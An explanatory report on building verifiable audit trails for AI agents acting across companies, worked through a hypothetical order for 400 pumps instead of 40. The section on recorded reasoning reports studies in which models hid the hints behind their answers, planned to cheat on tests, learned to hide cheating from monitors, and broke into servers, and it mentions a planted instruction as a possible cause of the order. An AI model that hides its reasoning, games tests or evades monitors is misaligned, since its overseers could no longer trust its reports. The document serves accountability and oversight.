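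The draft has more institutional support than Sharif's, but no working group had adopted it under the August version's name. At an IETF meeting in Shenzhen, Birkholz and colleagues asked for a new working group or, failing that, for adoption by the group responsible for vCon, a format for recorded conversations between people. IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of slides from a later meeting, proposes carrying the agent's record inside a vCon file. IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* listed three drafts that cited the format in July, one of which depends on it. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal for an IETF session on auditing agents, includes the format among possible solutions. Birkholz and colleagues point to a code repository under XOR's name as evidence of use, but do not name any company that keeps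 its logs this way. They say they have not yet tested the part about files on real sessions.

The two formats would leave the investigator of the pump order with different gaps:

| Information | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity ordered | Hash only | In the tool call |
| Buyer's request | Optional hash | In a message, if the text is present |
| Time of the order | Mandatory | Optional |
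| Language model | Optional | Mandatory for each session |
| System prompt | No field, but a hash of the agent's configuration is recommended | No field of its own |
| Sampling settings | May be among the "operating parameters" recommended at the start | No field of their own |
| Permission before acting | Shown by the phase and outcome | No field of its own |
| Model's reasoning | Optional hash | Text or encrypted text, if available |

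Using both drafts would fill many of these gaps. B could keep the readable conversation in a restricted store and share the hashed entries more widely. But neither draft requires an operator to keep everything needed to run the agent again.

### What replay needs

"Replay" can mean two things. An investigator can read through a recorded session step by step, which needs only a good record. Or they can run the agent again from some point to see what it does, which needs a good deal more:

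- **The exact model version.** A provider may change the model behind a familiar name, or retire the old one.
- **The system prompt and list of tools.** A small change to either can alter what the model does.
- **The retrieved documents as they were.** The web page that mentioned boxes of ten may say something else by now.
- **The tool results.** The replay should feed these back from the record, because calling C's real order system would buy another 400 pumps.
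- **The sampling settings.** These control how the software picks words from the model's predictions.

Ezell and colleagues add the harness code and the original runtime environment. For serious incidents, they want developers to give investigators secure access to the model, possibly including its internals. B could not provide this access alone because the model belongs to M.

An investigator can rerun the agent to test explanations. If they suspect the web page, they can restore the prompt from just before the order and run it 100 times with the page and 100 times without it. If the agent orders 400 pumps in 30 of the runs with the page and in none of the runs without it, the page is very probably part of the cause. A single run would be weak evidence, because the same prompt can produce different orders.

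### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

A language model gives a score to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A token with score *z* has a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. A lower temperature gives the most likely token a higher probability.

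Suppose the model gives "40" a probability of 90% and "400" a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them, which leaves "400" with about 1.2%. An investigator who mistakenly replayed the step at 0.5 would see the error about once in 80 runs instead of once in 10, and might well conclude that the model hadn't caused it.

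A model can give a different output for the same input even when it is rerun with the recorded seed, the number that starts the random draws. This can happen even with the temperature set to zero, when the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling at that moment. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and everything after that token may change too.

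Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent an open model the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the server's load, all 1,000 answers were identical. So exact replay is possible, but B can't achieve it by keeping better logs. The model provider has to arrange it in advance, and responses may be slower.

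An investigator seldom needs exact replay. If the log contains the original output, the investigator already knows what the model produced, and repeated runs can show how likely that output was.

### What context trimming destroys

A log can contain a complete conversation without showing which parts of it were in the model's context at each step. Suppose the buyer asks for 40 pumps in the third entry of A's log, the harness shortens the conversation at the 150th, and the agent delegates the order in the 212th. By then, the model may have had only a summary that mentioned "a bulk order of pumps", but someone reading the log would assume that the number was still in its context.

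The investigator can't reliably recreate that summary, because a model usually writes it and a second attempt may include the quantity that the first one left out. The harness therefore has to save the summary when it is created and record which earlier entries the summary replaced. Neither draft has a dedicated entry for this, though an operator could add a system event in the format of Birkholz and colleagues.

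A harness can record the prompt at every step by storing each piece of text once and keeping, for each step, a list of the pieces in the prompt. The lists would take up little space, and an auditor could use them to check whether the 40 was still in the prompt. Saving the whole prompt at every step would be simplest, but the log would grow quickly because each prompt repeats most of the previous one. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts from 200 steps add up to about 20 million tokens, although the conversation contains only 200,000.

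### Whether recorded reasoning explains an action

A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, so the reasoning entry is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if B's agent wrote "the supplier sells boxes of ten, so 40 boxes makes 400" just before it ordered, that calculation may not be what led to the order.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the mismatch in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. These models are old now, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. But the result is a good reason not to rule out a cause just because the reasoning omits it. The planted instruction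 may have caused the order even if the reasoning of B's agent never mentions it.

Other evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning can reveal its intentions. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which OpenAI's models planned in their written reasoning to cheat on tests before they did so. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. OpenAI also concluded that its chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the Hugging Face agents in time, although this shows only that reasoning can expose misbehaviour, not that it is always complete.

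These results are compatible. A hint in a multiple-choice question can influence an answer without any written reasoning, whereas breaking into another company's servers takes a long plan that is hard to carry out without writing any of it down. The pump order is more like the hint, because copying the wrong number from a web page takes no reasoning, so the written reasoning might not mention it.

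Baker and colleagues also found that a model penalised during training for writing about cheating could learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping. An investigator who relies on a model's logged reasoning should therefore ask the provider whether it trained the model this way. The answer belongs in the system documentation because the log would not show it.

Recorded reasoning is best used as a source of hypotheses to test. If the agent wrote about boxes of ten, the investigator can check whether the catalogue in its prompt mentioned boxes, then remove that line and run the step again many times. If the orders for 400 disappear, the result supports the agent's explanation. If they continue, the cause is probably somewhere else in the prompt.

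## Recording which agent acted and on whose authority

Suppose repeated runs show that a line in a catalogue led B's agent to order 400 pumps. C still has to work out whom to bill, which depends on whose agent placed the order and who authorised it to buy. C's log may not help much, because agents often act under somebody else's name.

### Borrowed logins and shared keys

People commonly share their passwords with agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity. Others run agents on their own computers under their user accounts, or give them an API key, a secret that lets anyone who has it use a service.

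If A's purchasing agent signed in to B's website as the buyer, B's log would show the buyer asking for pumps, and an investigator could not tell whether the person or the agent had entered the number. A shared API key is one reason C's log might identify only company B, and a thief using the key would look the same as B. NIST notes that people often leave keys readable in configuration files and logs, so an audit trail that copies whole requests could expose the keys to anyone who reads it.

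*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone: impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, a service cannot tell the agent from the person. An audit trail needs delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the service can see that the agent is acting for the person.

### An identity for each running agent

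Delegation works only if the agent has its own identity. The methods for providing one come from cloud computing, where companies needed to identify ordinary programs. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each running program a name such as `spiffe://company-b.example/sourcing-agent` and a short-lived certificate or token to prove it. Before issuing the certificate or token, software called SPIRE checks facts about the program, such as which machine it is running on, so nobody has to store a password for the program in a file.

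The IETF working group WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is extending this approach. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) gives an example in which a program presents two tokens. The first names the program and contains its public key. The program signs the second with its private key to prove that the first belongs to it. Someone who copied the first token from a log could not use it without the private key.

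How long an identity should last is less obvious. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response by the identity company SpruceID to a US government consultation, recommends giving each agent a lasting identity, tied to the organisation that owns it, and permissions that last for one task or session. McGuinness also prefers stable names, and warns against deriving an agent's name from its key because the name would change whenever the operator replaced the key. A stable name makes it possible to follow one agent over several months, but it covers many runs and probably several versions of the software, so log entries still need fields for the version and session.

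### Token exchange and the "act" field

OAuth is the usual way to give software limited access to a service without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues a token, which is a signed piece of text, and the software presents it to the service. The token typically contains its issuer (`iss`), the person it concerns (`sub`, for subject), the service it is meant for (`aud`, for audience), an expiry time (`exp`) and the permitted actions (`scope`).

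RFC 8693 lets software trade one token for another. A's purchasing agent would send A's authorisation server one token representing the buyer and another identifying the agent. The server checks both and can issue a new token in which the subject is still the buyer and an `act` field (for actor) identifies the agent. When a second agent takes over the job, the server puts that agent in `act` and nests the earlier one inside it, so the current actor is always outermost and the earliest is the most deeply nested. A `may_act` field can specify in advance who may act for the subject.

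Under RFC 8693, the server decides whether to include the actor in the token it issues, and the agent doesn't have to send a token identifying itself. One of the standard's examples leaves that token out, and the result is impersonation. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have no record of an agent in its logs.

### Tokens within one company

Inside C, an order may pass through separate programs for stock, pricing, payment and shipping. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token for these internal steps that lasts for minutes or less. C's public order service would exchange the token it received for a transaction token containing the user's identity, the purpose of the request and chosen details such as the quantity. Every later program would receive the same signed token. If a fault in the pricing program changed the quantity from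 40 to 400, the next program could detect the error by comparing the order with the token.

Transaction tokens are further along than the other drafts discussed here. By late August the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on the text and aimed to submit it in December to the steering group that approves standards. But each token is for use within a "trust domain", a group of systems under common security controls, which will often mean a single company. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposed using the `act` field in these tokens to record agents. That version of the draft was due to expire on 23 November.

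### From one company to the next

C has no reason to accept a token issued by A's server, which it may never have heard of. Each company therefore issues its own token after checking one from its neighbour. McGuinness works through a travel booking that crosses from one company to another in this way. With a third company added, the pump order would go as follows:

1. A's purchasing agent asks A's authorisation server for a grant addressed to B's server. The grant gives the buyer as the subject and the purchasing agent as the actor.
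2. B's server checks A's signature and its own policy, then issues a token for B's sourcing service.
3. B's sourcing agent presents that token and proof of its own identity. B's server issues a grant addressed to C's server, with the sourcing agent as the current actor and the purchasing agent nested inside.
4. C's server checks B's signature and issues the token that the sourcing agent uses to place the order.

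A and B need an agreement beforehand, and so do B and C. McGuinness's draft standardises how to record who is acting for whom, but leaves the companies to decide which agents may act for which people. This version of the draft expired on 1 November 2026.

### The token that C receives

Decoded, the token from step 4 might look like this. The comments are not part of the format.

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.supplier-c.example",
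  "sub": "https://id.company-a.example/users/buyer-17",   // the buyer
  "sub_profile": "user",
  "client_id": "company-b-sourcing",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier-c.example",
  "jti": "c-20261201-0093",
  "iat": 1796133780,                                      // 14:03:00
  "exp": 1796134080,                                      // 14:08:00
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm27xK..." },                          // the agent's key
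  "act": {
    "sub": "urn:agent:sourcing.company-b.example",        // sourcing agent
    "iss": "https://auth.company-b.example",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "urn:agent:purchasing.company-a.example",    // purchasing agent
      "iss": "https://auth.company-a.example",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The `client_id` identifies the account that B's software holds with C. Many services treat it as the name of whoever is acting, but several of B's agents may share it. The `act` field identifies the particular agent by the same name B's gateway used in its log entry.

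C can check some of this much better than the rest:

| Point at issue | C's evidence |
|---|---|
| The token is genuine and current | C checks its own server's signature and the dates |
| B's sourcing agent placed the order | B's server vouched for the agent, which proved that it held the key in `cnf` |
| The agent was acting for a buyer at A | B's word |
| A's purchasing agent passed the job to B | B's word |
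| The agent had permission to create orders | C's own server granted it |
| The agent had permission to order 400 pumps | None, because the token contains no quantity |

B's server checked A's signature in step 2, but C never saw it. McGuinness points out that copying earlier actors into a new token does not mean the current issuer has independently authenticated them. RFC 8693 calls these earlier actors "informational only" and forbids services to consider them when deciding whether to allow access. This rule makes sense for access control, because C should not admit an agent based on a name it cannot check. It is a drawback for an audit trail, because nobody's access depends on the nested entries and a mistake in them could go unnoticed until an investigator needs them.

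The missing quantity is easier to fix. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions than a short label such as `orders:create`. B's grant could include a limit of 40 pumps, so that C would refuse an order for 400. The companies would have to agree on how to express such a limit, and the limit would help only if A's agent had passed the number on.

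B might also object because the token reveals its customer to C, which could then offer to sell to A directly. McGuinness recommends including only the actors a recipient needs to know about. If an issuer wants to hide an actor that matters for security, it should refuse the request instead of leaving that actor out of the chain without saying so.

### Chains that C could check

Three individual proposals from June and July 2026 would give C evidence about earlier actors beyond B's own claims. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) has each authorisation server sign a statement, called an actor receipt, about the actor it added. The receipts travel with the token, and each new one contains a hash of the one before it. C could then check that A's server signed the entry for the purchasing agent, so B could not invent a customer. But C would need to know and trust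 A's server. That is feasible among a few regular partners and much harder for a supplier whose orders come through many intermediaries.

A dishonest server could still sign a statement about an agent that had never taken part. In *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), each agent therefore signs a proof before the server issues its token. The proof identifies the agent, the subject and the service the agent wants the token for, and the server may not issue a token for anything beyond that. This protects C only if C requires proofs, because a server that had invented an agent could leave its proof out. The proofs are explicitly not intended to show consent to a specific action, so the purchasing agent's proof would show that it meant to deal with B, but not that it asked for 40 pumps.

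*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also has agents sign each step, but keeps the signatures out of the token. The authorisation server stores them and adds only a running hash to the token, which it computes from the previous hash and the new signature. C can check that the hash continues from one step to the next, and an auditor can later compare it with the stored signatures. The token can show C the full chain, selected actors or only the current actor. B could therefore hide A from its supplier without destroying the evidence.

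Prasad and colleagues expect servers to record the signature from each step, the agent's authenticated identity, references to the old and new tokens, the intended recipient and the times. The servers should keep these records for at least the life of the longest-lasting token plus a period for audits. Storing the signatures on servers saves space in the token but leaves the evidence with parties in the dispute. If B's server lost its signatures, C would have a hash and nothing to compare it with.

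The buyer signs nothing in any of the three proposals. Their name is in the token because A's server put it there.

### Authority that changes

A token records what an agent was permitted to do when a server issued it. The permission may have changed by the time the agent acts:

| Time | Event | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40:00 | The buyer asks for 40 pumps | A |
| 13:41:00 | A's server lets the purchasing agent pass the job to B | A |
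| 14:03:00 | C's server issues a five-minute token to B's sourcing agent | C |
| 14:03:10 | The buyer cancels, and A's server revokes the purchasing agent's authority | A |
| 14:03:22 | The sourcing agent orders 400 pumps | B and C |
| 14:08:00 | The token expires | C |

With the whole sequence, an investigator can see that the buyer withdrew permission 12 seconds before the order and that C had no way of knowing. Someone who looked up the purchasing agent's permissions that evening would find none and might conclude that nobody had authorised the order, while someone who looked only at C's token would conclude that the order was authorised.

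This results from how the standards work, not from a fault in one company's software. Under RFC 8693, an exchange is a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. McGuinness notes that when a person revokes an agent's authority, tokens already issued further down the chain remain valid until they expire, and he recommends short lifetimes. A service can also check with an authorisation server whether a token is still active, but the result from C's server would be correct only if notice of the revocation had reached it from A through B. The log should therefore record both when someone revoked permission and when each company found out.

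Permissions can also narrow as they pass along the chain. If B's agent asks for permission to create orders and open a credit account, C's server may grant only permission to create orders. RFC 8693 requires the server to state what it granted when this differs from the request. Keeping both the request and the server's response would let an investigator see that the agent had asked for more than it was granted.

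The log should record more about an approval than that someone clicked "allow". NIST warns that agents which ask too often train people to approve without thinking, and that the approvals then no longer establish accountability. SpruceID suggests that an agent's request for extra permission should make sense to someone who reads it later, out of context. For example, the request could read "Approve order of 400 pumps from C?" rather than "Allow tool call?" It would also be useful to log how many requests the person had received that hour and how quickly they answered, because an approval given in half a second, after 50 others, is weak evidence that they considered the quantity.

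### The NCCoE project

The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds and documents example security systems, took up these problems in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project and asked for comments by 2 April. They posed two questions about auditing and non-repudiation (preventing someone from later denying what they did): how to make agents log their actions and intent in a way that others can verify and nobody can tamper with, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation.

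The paper lists OAuth and SPIFFE among the standards the project might use. The project is meant to produce a practice guide based on a system built in NCCoE's laboratories. It would initially cover agents within an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use, and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. C might well put B's sourcing agent in that category, so the guide may not help with the hardest part of the pump order. SpruceID urged NCCoE to demonstrate an agent working across many outside organisations instead.

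By November the centre had used a new online hub to publish a summary of the comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper uses "AI".) It had also replaced the fixed comment period with rolling feedback, and was still gathering views on whether to build a demonstration. In a blog post that also draws on the comments, NIST argues that companies should use existing identity standards before waiting for new ones, and promises a further post on design principles. The advice to use existing standards is good for a company whose agents share passwords, but it does not answer either of the auditing questions.

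### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies have a reason to record human consent, since someone has to bear the loss when a customer disputes a charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, does this with signed records called mandates. In that first version, a cart mandate covers a purchase the shopper is present to approve. The merchant signs the exact items and price, and the shopper authorises the same cart with a key on their own device. An intent mandate covers purchases the agent will make later by itself. It describes what the shopper wants, sets an expiry time and can include limits such as a list of permitted merchants. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent took part.

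With a cart mandate, C would have signed a cart of 400 pumps, which the buyer would have had to authorise. Either the buyer would have noticed the extra zero, or C would have strong evidence of consent. An intent mandate's usefulness would depend more on its wording, because the agent writes the description and the person only confirms it. C could check the quantity ordered against "40 pumps", but not against "pumps for the new site". The intermediary adds a further complication, because AP2's basic case is a shopper with their own agent. Here, A's buyer might sign a mandate for B and B another for C, and an investigator would again have to connect the two.

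Valid signatures do not prove that the order was what the buyer wanted. Prasad and colleagues caution that a valid chain does not imply that an action complies with a company's own policy, and it is even weaker evidence of what a person intended. If the buyer meant 40 and typed 400, every token and mandate would still be valid. Similarly, if C sold its pumps in boxes of ten, the buyer could authorise a cart containing "40" and C would ship 400, with both signatures genuine. To decide who was at fault, the investigator would need the product description shown on the buyer's screen, which none of these tokens contains.

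## Linking entries held by different organisations

The product description would be in A's records, and the number of pumps shipped would be in C's. Before using the two records together, an investigator has to establish that they concern the same order. That could be hard if B sent C hundreds of orders that day for different customers. The time, item and price would narrow the search, but the investigator could easily mix up two similar orders placed a minute apart. Software companies handle this better in their own systems by passing a shared identifier along with every request.

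### How a trace works

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a common format for this identifier so that monitoring tools from different vendors can work together. The identifier travels in a header, a line of extra information attached to a web request. When A's purchasing agent calls B, the header might look like this:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1f0b9e5d3a4826b1e4f7092a6dc583-a2c94e07d81b536f-01
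```

It has four parts:

| Part | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | version | The version of the header format |
| `7c1f...c583` | trace-id | A random identifier for the whole task |
| `a2c9...536f` | parent-id | The caller's identifier for this one request |
| `01` | trace-flags | Whether the caller may have recorded the request |

B's software checks the header and creates an ID for its own work. It logs that ID along with the trace-id and parent-id it received. For each request it sends on, it keeps the trace-id and replaces the parent-id with the ID of the operation making the request. C then does the same. W3C standardised only the header, so each company still decides what else to log and who can see it.

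With the IDs shortened to two characters, the three companies might hold these entries for the pump order:

| Held by | Event | Own ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The buyer asks for pumps | a1 | none |
| A | The purchasing agent calls B | a2 | a1 |
| B | The sourcing agent works on the job | b1 | a2 |
| B | It requests C's catalogue | b2 | b1 |
| C | The catalogue service replies | c1 | b2 |
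| B | It sends an order | b3 | b1 |
| C | The order service accepts the order | c2 | b3 |

To rebuild the sequence of calls, an investigator collects every entry with the trace-id `7c1f...c583`, starts with the one that has no parent, and places each of the others under the entry whose ID matches its parent ID:

```
a1  buyer's request
└── a2  call to B
    └── b1  sourcing job
        ├── b2  catalogue request
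        │   └── c1  catalogue reply
        └── b3  order sent
            └── c2  order accepted
```

The investigator can now follow the quantity down the tree. If a2 contains 40 and b3 contains 400, the number changed while B's agent was working on the job.

If B refuses to share its log, C's two entries still have the right trace-id, which links them to the buyer's request. But their parents, b2 and b3, are missing, so the investigator can't tell how the request became an order.

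The tree shows which operation called which, but not what influenced a decision. If a line in C's catalogue led B's agent to order 400, then c1 caused b3, even though they are on separate branches. The investigator would need the agent's prompt to connect them.

The `traceparent` header can also identify only one task's trace. If A's agent combined one buyer's request for 40 pumps with another's for 360, the order would belong to two traces. OpenTelemetry lets an entry link to other traces, but A's software would have to add the link when it combined the requests.

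### Where the trace breaks

Traces work well inside one company because the same engineers control every system. Between companies, the header that carries the trace identifier may be lost. A security gateway might strip headers it doesn't recognise, or a company might deliberately remove the identifier because it lets outsiders link requests they would otherwise see separately. W3C allows services to restart a trace for privacy reasons but asks vendors to do so as little as possible.

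Software also starts a new trace when a request arrives without a header or with an invalid one. Suppose B's agent puts the job in a queue and another program picks it up the next morning. Unless the queue stored the trace-id with the job, that program will start a second trace for the order, with no apparent connection to A. B can repair this by logging the old and new identifiers together, but it has to plan for this in advance.

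Sampling is a bigger problem for audits because it omits entries on purpose. Recording every request is expensive, so a monitoring tool may keep only one trace in 100. If A, B and C each sampled independently at that rate, they would all keep their entries for only one task in a million. The flag at the end of `traceparent` helps them coordinate, because B and C can record whatever A has marked. But the flag is only a recommendation, and C sometimes has good reason to ignore it. W3C warns that an attacker could set the flag on a flood of requests to overload a service or run up its monitoring bill.

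Some tools wait until a request finishes and then decide whether to keep its trace, based on how long it took or how it ended. This is sensible for finding faults, but the order for 400 pumps would look like a quick success, so its trace could be discarded. An audit trail therefore can't rely on sampled traces and needs its own entry for every order and payment that includes the trace-id.

If B's agent orders through C's website using a web browser, the browser won't normally add B's trace-id to its requests, so C's log shows what looks like an ordinary customer. B could modify the browser to send the trace-id in a `traceparent` header, but this could break the page. Pages often request data from other domains, and browsers block such a request if it contains a header that the other server hasn't agreed to accept.

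Many counterparties never agreed to take part in tracing. Even if OpenAI's agent had sent a trace-id with every request to the Medicare portal, the trace-id would have helped only if Services Australia's server had saved it, and web servers don't usually log unfamiliar headers. When there is no shared trace-id, the best substitute is often an identifier that the business needs anyway. For example, C probably gave B an order number, which both companies have reasons to keep.

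A matching trace-id also doesn't prove that two entries belong to the same request. The header is unsigned, so anyone who has seen a trace-id can attach it to an unrelated request. W3C mentions forged identifiers as a way to make monitoring data unusable. An investigator should treat a match as a good lead and check it against the contents of the entries.

### What the agent protocols specify

In the pump order, A's agent might call B's using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025 that lets one agent delegate a task to another. B's agent might reach C's order service using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools.

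MCP's current version is dated 28 July 2026. The next is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), in the current specification, reserves a place for `traceparent` in each message's metadata. The sender may omit it, but if it is included, its value must follow W3C's format. A server must, however, reject any request that omits the protocol version. Because the trace-id is inside the message, it should survive a gateway that strips unfamiliar web headers.

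Several tools were already passing trace-ids this way. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project standardised the names so that a trace could continue from the agent's software through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next.

The same release removed MCP's session identifier, which C could previously have used to group an agent's requests. A server that needs to keep state between requests now gives the agent an explicit identifier, such as a `basket_id`, which the model includes in later tool calls. This could make some investigations easier. For example, if a basket still held 360 pumps from an earlier job, both B's and C's logs could show that the agent had reused the basket.

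MCP is also retiring its logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the agent's software. The feature still works, but the project advises developers not to adopt it in new software and to write to a local error stream or use OpenTelemetry instead (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's list of deprecated features allows removal in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, which the new schedule would put in September (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Deprecated features*, a Model Context Protocol guide for Python programmers, confirms that nothing in the protocol replaces it. Without the feature, B will receive fewer of C's log messages automatically, though it was never an audit trail.

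Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, argues that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. This criticism is fair on logging but slightly overstated on tracing, since the July version specifies where to put a trace-id and how to format it. Dumbris (2026) reports in *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps* that the project's own roadmap lists audit trails as a gap to be filled by optional extensions.

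A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. This is apparently still the latest version, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) listed it as the supported one on 2 November. The project's guidance, *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, recommends that agents on both sides take part in tracing, for example by sending W3C's headers. It also recommends that both sides log the task identifier and trace-id, and audit significant events such as task creation. An agent can work without following these recommendations.

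A2A messages don't contain the user's identity, so companies establish it separately, through credentials in the HTTP headers. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes using A2A at Eon, a cloud data company. Although her team would choose it again, they found that it carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance for a second person to check an answer.

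Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that fills part of the gap. It defines a trace made up of steps, each a call to a tool or to another agent. If the second agent also supports the extension, its steps can appear inside those of the first. A could then receive a list of everything B's agent did to fill the order, but the list would be B's own account.

A trace is hardest to keep together where the protocols meet. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, notes that a request can now pass from one agent to another and then through a gateway to MCP tools, with separate monitoring at each layer. For the pump order, B's software would have to copy the trace-id from the web header of A's A2A request into the metadata of its own MCP request to C. If it doesn't, A and C can each follow their own protocol's advice and still have no shared trace-id in their logs.

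Adoption is another limit. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found that only five of 22 AI firms used A2A. MCP is much more popular. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, but downloads don't show how many systems using MCP pass trace-ids along.

### The Kuehlewind and Birkholz architecture

Even a complete trace wouldn't show who made each request, for whom, or with what permission. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose an auditing architecture, published in May 2026, that adds this information. Every participant writes its own records, and a shared "audit context" sent with each request links those records. The context starts with a trace-id like W3C's and adds identity, delegation and the current state of authorisation. Because the records contain the same identifiers, no central body has to match them.

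There are four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Example from the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | The buyer asks for 40 pumps |
| Action | A call to a system, recorded where it takes effect | C accepts an order for 400 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with what limits | A's agent passes the job to B's |
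| Authorisation transition | A permission granted, widened, narrowed, revoked or expired | The buyer cancels |

C's action record might look like this, with the identifiers shortened:

```
{
  "event_id": "c2",
  "trace_id": "7c1f...c583",
  "parent_id": "b3",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:03:22.460Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "sourcing-b" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "buyer-17" },
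  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "orders.supplier-c.example",
    "operation": "create_order"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["buyer-17", "purchasing-a", "sourcing-b"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["orders:create"],
    "expires_at": "2026-12-01T14:08:00Z"
  }
}
```

This combines much of what an investigator would otherwise have to gather from C's server log, B's log and the access token, but it still lacks the quantity. The draft's example of an action record gives the operation but not its arguments, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend referring to the results of tool calls by hash, so C would have to keep the order itself elsewhere.

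The audit context can travel inside the access token or in web headers. Headers seem the better choice for the parent ID because they can change with every request. An authorisation server fixes a token's contents when it issues the token, so if B's agent used one token to request the catalogue and then place the order, both requests would have the same parent ID.

The records then go to an auditing service, which converts them to a common form, signs them and passes them to a store. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want this service to be separate from the agent it records. They allow one company to run both, but warn that the service may then collude with the agent.

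An auditor can require either, both or neither of two further safeguards, depending on how strong the evidence needs to be. Attestation provides evidence of what software was running when a record was produced. A transparency log, which is an append-only register, issues a receipt proving that the record existed in that form when the log registered it. The draft calls for important records to be registered before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows.

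The proposal handles requests between companies in two ways that are in tension. It requires the delegation chain to be append-only, so that B can't remove A's agent from it. But it also suggests that, for privacy, a company could replace the chain with an opaque identifier when a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to that identifier in its own store. C would then need B's cooperation to learn who was behind the order. This may be a reasonable compromise between business partners, but it brings back the problem of a company that won't share its log.

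Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture has other limits besides having no answer to a service that refuses to record. It can't help if the operators in every role collude, and it doesn't make the model behind the agent behave well. The draft is also unfinished. They describe its field names as placeholders and leave the actual formats to future specifications. In one place the draft says the user is the subject of every token, but its example token names the agent as the subject.

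### When clocks disagree

Each record's timestamp comes from the clock of the computer that wrote it, and computer clocks drift. An ordinary quartz clock that gains 20 millionths of a second every second will be 1.7 seconds fast after a day. Computers correct this by regularly checking a time server, which usually keeps them within a small fraction of a second. But a misconfigured computer can drift for days before anyone notices.

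Suppose that C's server has not synchronised for six days and is 10 seconds fast, while B's clock is exact. Through a fault, C's catalogue states a minimum order of 400 pumps, and B's agent orders that many:

| True time | Event | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:16.000 | C sends the catalogue page with the false minimum | 14:03:26.000 (C) |
| 14:03:22.410 | B's agent sends an order for 400 | 14:03:22.410 (B) |
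| 14:03:22.460 | C receives the order | 14:03:32.460 (C) |

An investigator who sorted the entries by logged time would put B's order first. It would look as though B's agent had come up with 400 by itself and C had published the minimum about four seconds later. B would therefore seem to be at fault, when the fault was C's.

Financial regulators have long had to deal with this problem, because the order of two trades can matter a great deal. The EU's 2017 rules on business clocks set limits on how far a trading firm's clock could be from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC):

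| Activity | Maximum error |
|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds |
| Most other electronic trading | 1 millisecond |
| Trading by voice | 1 second |

The rules also required firms to identify exactly where in their systems they applied timestamps. An agent's log needs the same information, because "14:03:22" could be when the model finished writing the tool call, when the harness sent it or when the reply arrived, and these can be several seconds apart.

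Agents that take seconds over each step probably don't need the precision of high-frequency traders. A limit of one second, as for trading by voice, would have prevented the mistake in the example. It would not be enough to show which of two programs inside C's order system acted first, because they may act within milliseconds of each other.

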